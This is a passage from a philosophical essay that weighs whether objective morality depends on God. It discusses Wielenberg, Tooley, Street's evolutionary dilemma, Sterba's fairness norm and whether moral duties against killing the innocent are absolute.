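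A creator's existence does not by itself explain why anything is good. In *Whether God Exists Is Irrelevant to Ethics*, David Kyle Johnson (2025) considers what makes moral statements true. If God is loving, the statement "God is loving" is true, but that does not explain why love is good. Plato's theory of Forms has the same problem. A chair is a chair because it can support someone sitting down, and resembling an ideal Chair would add nothing to this. People who doubt that the ideal Chair exists still believe in chairs. Johnson admits that secular theories face a similar difficulty, since a utilitarian must explain why producing happiness makes an act right. Perhaps the best anyone can do is assume an axiom.

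If so, Wielenberg's basic facts are no less explained than a theist's. Both accounts end with an unexplained moral claim, such as "pain is bad" or "a loving God's nature is good". The theist can say that one basic being explains many moral truths, whereas a realist may need a long list of basic truths. That would be an advantage if the explanation worked, but it would have to outweigh the drawback of also having to assume that God exists. Someone who believes in God for other reasons already makes that assumption.

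Tooley goes further and tries to prove that basic moral truths do not depend on God. If there are any moral truths, he argues, then some, such as the badness of pain, hold in every possible world, meaning that they could not have been false. He then points out that ontological arguments, which are meant to prove from the idea of God alone that God must exist, would also prove the existence of an all-powerful and perfectly evil being. He infers that God does not exist in every possible world, and that pain is bad even in some worlds without God.

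The comparison with an evil being is a good reason to distrust ontological arguments, but a bad proof that God must exist does not show that God might not have existed. Water is necessarily H2O, although nobody could discover this by thinking about the word "water", and a theist could say that God's existence is necessary in a similar way. Tooley therefore needs a separate argument that a world without God is possible. His conclusion is also conditional, because he thinks nobody has convincingly refuted Mackie's view that no moral claim is true. If Mackie was right, God's existence would not make ethics possible either.

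### Wielenberg's argument from psychopaths

Wielenberg also argues that divine command theorists cannot explain the obligations of psychopaths who lack a conscience and cannot understand moral authority. A command must reach the people it binds in a form they can recognise as having authority over them. If these psychopaths cannot recognise that authority, God has not commanded them to do anything. If obligations depend on God's commands, they then have no obligations, and a psychopath who murders someone does nothing wrong.

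The argument seems to apply to Adam Lloyd Johnson's view that obligations arise when God makes people aware of what they should do, through conscience or direct commands. A theist might answer that psychopaths usually know which acts other people consider forbidden, and that this is enough to bind them, since atheists can be bound by God's commands without knowing who gave them. But an atheist with a conscience still recognises a demand, whereas Wielenberg's psychopath sees only that other people will object.

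A theist could instead accept that such people have no obligations. Their acts would still be terrible, since Craig and Robert Adams do not base goodness and badness on commands, and society could still lock these people up. This is consistent, but it means giving up the ordinary belief that a psychopath's murders are wrong. A better reply may be that God's command binds everyone, but people who cannot understand it are not to blame for breaking it. The theist would then have to give up the idea that a command binds only those who can recognise its authority. Realists have less trouble, because they can say that murder is wrong whether or not the murderer can see it.

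### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Realists have more trouble explaining how people came to know moral facts. Street's 2006 argument starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared for their children left more descendants than those who did not, and almost everyone now believes that parents should care for their children. If moral truth is independent of what people value, realists must explain how it relates to this evolutionary history.

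Deontologists might say that evolution's influence on our moral beliefs has no relation to moral truth. But then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led people to the truth, as if someone hoping to reach Bermuda had let the wind and tides steer the boat. They might instead say that our ancestors survived because they grasped moral truths. But biologists have a simpler explanation, since caring for children spreads the parents' genes whether or not it is good.

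Street avoids the problem by making moral truth depend on what people value, so she gives up objectivism. She accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula, who valued torturing people above everything else, could have most reason to torture them. Korsgaard's theory rules this out only if her argument for valuing other people's humanity succeeds.

Enoch and Wielenberg try to explain why evolved moral beliefs match moral truths without supposing that either caused the other. Enoch suggests that survival is at least somewhat good, so beliefs that evolved because they helped people survive will often be roughly right. Wielenberg suggests that any creature able to think about rights has rights, so the mental abilities that give people rights also allow them to believe they have rights. Each explanation assumes a moral claim, and Street asked why we should trust such claims. Realists can reply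 that no one can show that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of what they see.

Theists seem to have an easier answer, because God could have guided evolution so that people's moral beliefs would mostly be true. Wielenberg has argued that atheists would need no more luck than theists if the laws of nature could not have been different. Moral Apologetics' *Sweeping Contingency Under the Rug (Part 4)* replies that it is easier to believe that God exists necessarily than that the laws of nature are necessary. It adds that even necessary laws would not guarantee that human beings would evolve.

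But a god who guided evolution would solve the problem only if it wanted people to have true moral beliefs. Harrison tries to establish this without assuming that the god is good. He treats Reason as a mind that tells us to believe what is true. Because true beliefs generally help people stay alive, he concludes that Reason is probably benevolent and would also want us to look after ourselves and each other. That is a lot to infer from the usefulness of true beliefs, since a mind could want people to stay alive without being benevolent. Theists who begin with a perfectly good God have a different problem, because they have to rely on their own ideas of goodness, which evolution influenced too.

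The history of moral belief also counts against the idea that God carefully guided it. Tooley thinks it implausible that slavery seemed wrong to people during the long period before anyone abolished it. He also notes that the Old Testament prescribes death for adulterers and rebellious sons. Theists could reply that some people may have felt uneasy about slavery and kept quiet, and that moral understanding may have improved slowly. Secular realists can also say this, and they don't have to explain why God let it take so long. Theism therefore offers a way out of Street's dilemma only to people who already have good reason to believe that God wanted them to know right from wrong.

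### Sterba's norm of fairness

The philosopher James Sterba, an atheist who rejects divine command theory and thinks morality is objective, prompted much of the recent debate. He defended his view in *An Ethics without God That Is Compatible with Darwinian Evolution* (2024), then edited *Is an Ethics without God Possible?*, a special issue of the journal *Religions* in which most of the 2025 papers appeared. In one of them, Anne Jeffrey and Kelsey Maglio side with Kant, arguing that practical reason makes an objective ethics possible without God, but that belief in God protects people from losing heart.

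Sterba's most basic norm is to treat all relevant interests fairly. He defends it by imagining an egoist, who always puts their own interests first, and an altruist, who always puts other people's first. Neither can assume their own ranking is correct without begging the question. Sterba thinks the only fair solution is a compromise in which the more important interest wins, whoever has it. On this view, a person may eat their last meal instead of giving it to someone who wants a snack, but may not take a starving person's last meal for a snack. Sterba compares this norm with the laws of logic, which also hold without anyone having commanded them.

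Harrison objects that the rule against begging the question is a rule about what to believe. People can use it to compare the reasons they have, but it cannot give them reasons. If you had no reason to care about the starving person, you would have nothing to weigh against your wish for a snack. This objection is convincing, because someone can argue fairly and still behave selfishly. Sterba could treat fairness as a basic moral fact, as Wielenberg would, but then he would have little need for his argument about egoists and altruists.

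In *Can Ethics Exist Without God?*, Huffling (2025) thinks the comparison with logic fails because logic describes what is the case, while morality tells people what to do. Huffling, a follower of Aquinas, also objects to Craig's theory because it makes God a moral being, as if God had to live up to a standard, and because it uses a non-human being as the standard for human conduct. He instead bases morality on human nature, which he thinks has purposes because God designed it, and he doubts that evolution alone could provide them. Foot's account of natural goodness is one secular reply, since it does not require a designer.

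The two sides sometimes agree more than their theories suggest. Sterba imagines human nature changing so that people stabbed in the chest die, immediately spring back to life and feel intense pleasure. He says we would then be objectively required to stab people as often as possible. Adam Lloyd Johnson uses almost the same example. He thinks human acts are good when they resemble the love between the persons of the Trinity, and accepts that murder would be loving, and therefore good, if its victims enjoyed it and soon came back to life. Both treat the rule against killing as objective but dependent on facts about human beings.

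### Objective duties that can still give way

Even if one of these secular theories is true and the judge has an objective duty not to hang the prisoner, that duty may have exceptions. The judge must value the humanity of all eleven people under Korsgaard's argument, all eleven can object to dying under Scanlon's theory, and their interests in staying alive have equal weight under Sterba's norm. Each theory needs a further argument to show that the judge may never kill one of them to save the rest.

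A moral claim can be true in every possible world without forbidding an act in every circumstance. Tooley says that if there are moral truths, killing persons is intrinsically wrong in every possible world. This need not mean that killing is absolutely prohibited. Perhaps it is necessarily true that a person's innocence is a very strong reason not to kill them. That reason would still exist in a world where a judge ought to kill one innocent person to save a million.

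Theists can make the same mistake. Harrison compares Reason's prohibitions to a parent's warning to "never accept a lift from a stranger". Parents who say this mean that they strongly oppose it, not that they could not possibly want it, and most would make an exception for a child escaping a forest fire. If a god's "never" works the same way, it shows how seriously the god takes killing, but not that the god would forbid it in a catastrophe.

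A secular realist can include "never kill an innocent person" among the basic moral facts, relying on intuition, which O'Brien, in Public Discourse, distinguished from proof. Realists may not mind the lack of proof, because they cannot prove that pain is bad either. But hardly anyone doubts that pain is bad, whereas Ross, who also relied on intuition, thought the rule against killing the innocent might have an exception. An absolutist who appeals to intuition has to explain why Ross's intuition was mistaken.

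The naturalist philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks the search for this kind of authority was a mistake. In *Ethics Without Religion*, he observes that philosophers who rejected a religious foundation for ethics still yearned for an absolute one, and put the dictates of reason in God's place. He follows Darwin instead, and treats ethics as a human project that is never finished. On this view, a town could have excellent reasons to forbid its judges to frame an innocent person. It could teach the rule to every new judge and never make an exception. But it could not guarantee, as an absolutist wants to, that no later generation would have good reason to change the rule.
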